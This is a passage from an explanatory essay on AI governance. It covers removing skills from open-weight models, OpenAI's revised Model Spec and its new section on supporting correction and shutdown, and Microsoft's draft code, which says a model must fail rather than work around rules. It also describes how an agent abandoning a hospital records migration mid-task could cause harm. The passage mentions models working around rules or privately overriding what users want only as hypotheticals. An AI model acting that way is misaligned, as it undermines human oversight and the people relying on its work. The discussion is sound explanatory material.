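For an open-weight model, removing a skill may give more lasting protection than training the model to refuse, because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it to the model. But the ability to find software flaws is also useful for defence. A hospital's security staff, for example, look for the same flaws as an attacker, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software. Filtering the training data removes the skill for defenders and attackers alike, so safety competes with legitimate use here.

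In the same month, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and organised the rest around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

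The change is smaller than it may sound. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. A new section requires models to support correction and shutdown. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

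The Spec sets fixed limits and allows wide discretion within them, like the hospital that excludes one unsafe option and leaves the rest open. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override one of these limits, the principle of controlling side effects, though this may make little practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases, where judgement matters most. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them to do so.

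Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, gives clearer priority to constraint. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that follows this code must always be allowed to give up, just as a robot under a safety filter must always have room to brake.

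Giving up can cause harm, however. An agent moving a hospital's patient records to a new system might find halfway through that it cannot finish without breaking a rule. If it stops there, the records may be split between the two systems, and a doctor may be unable to look up a patient's allergies. To fail safely, the agent would have to be able to restore the old system until the move was complete.
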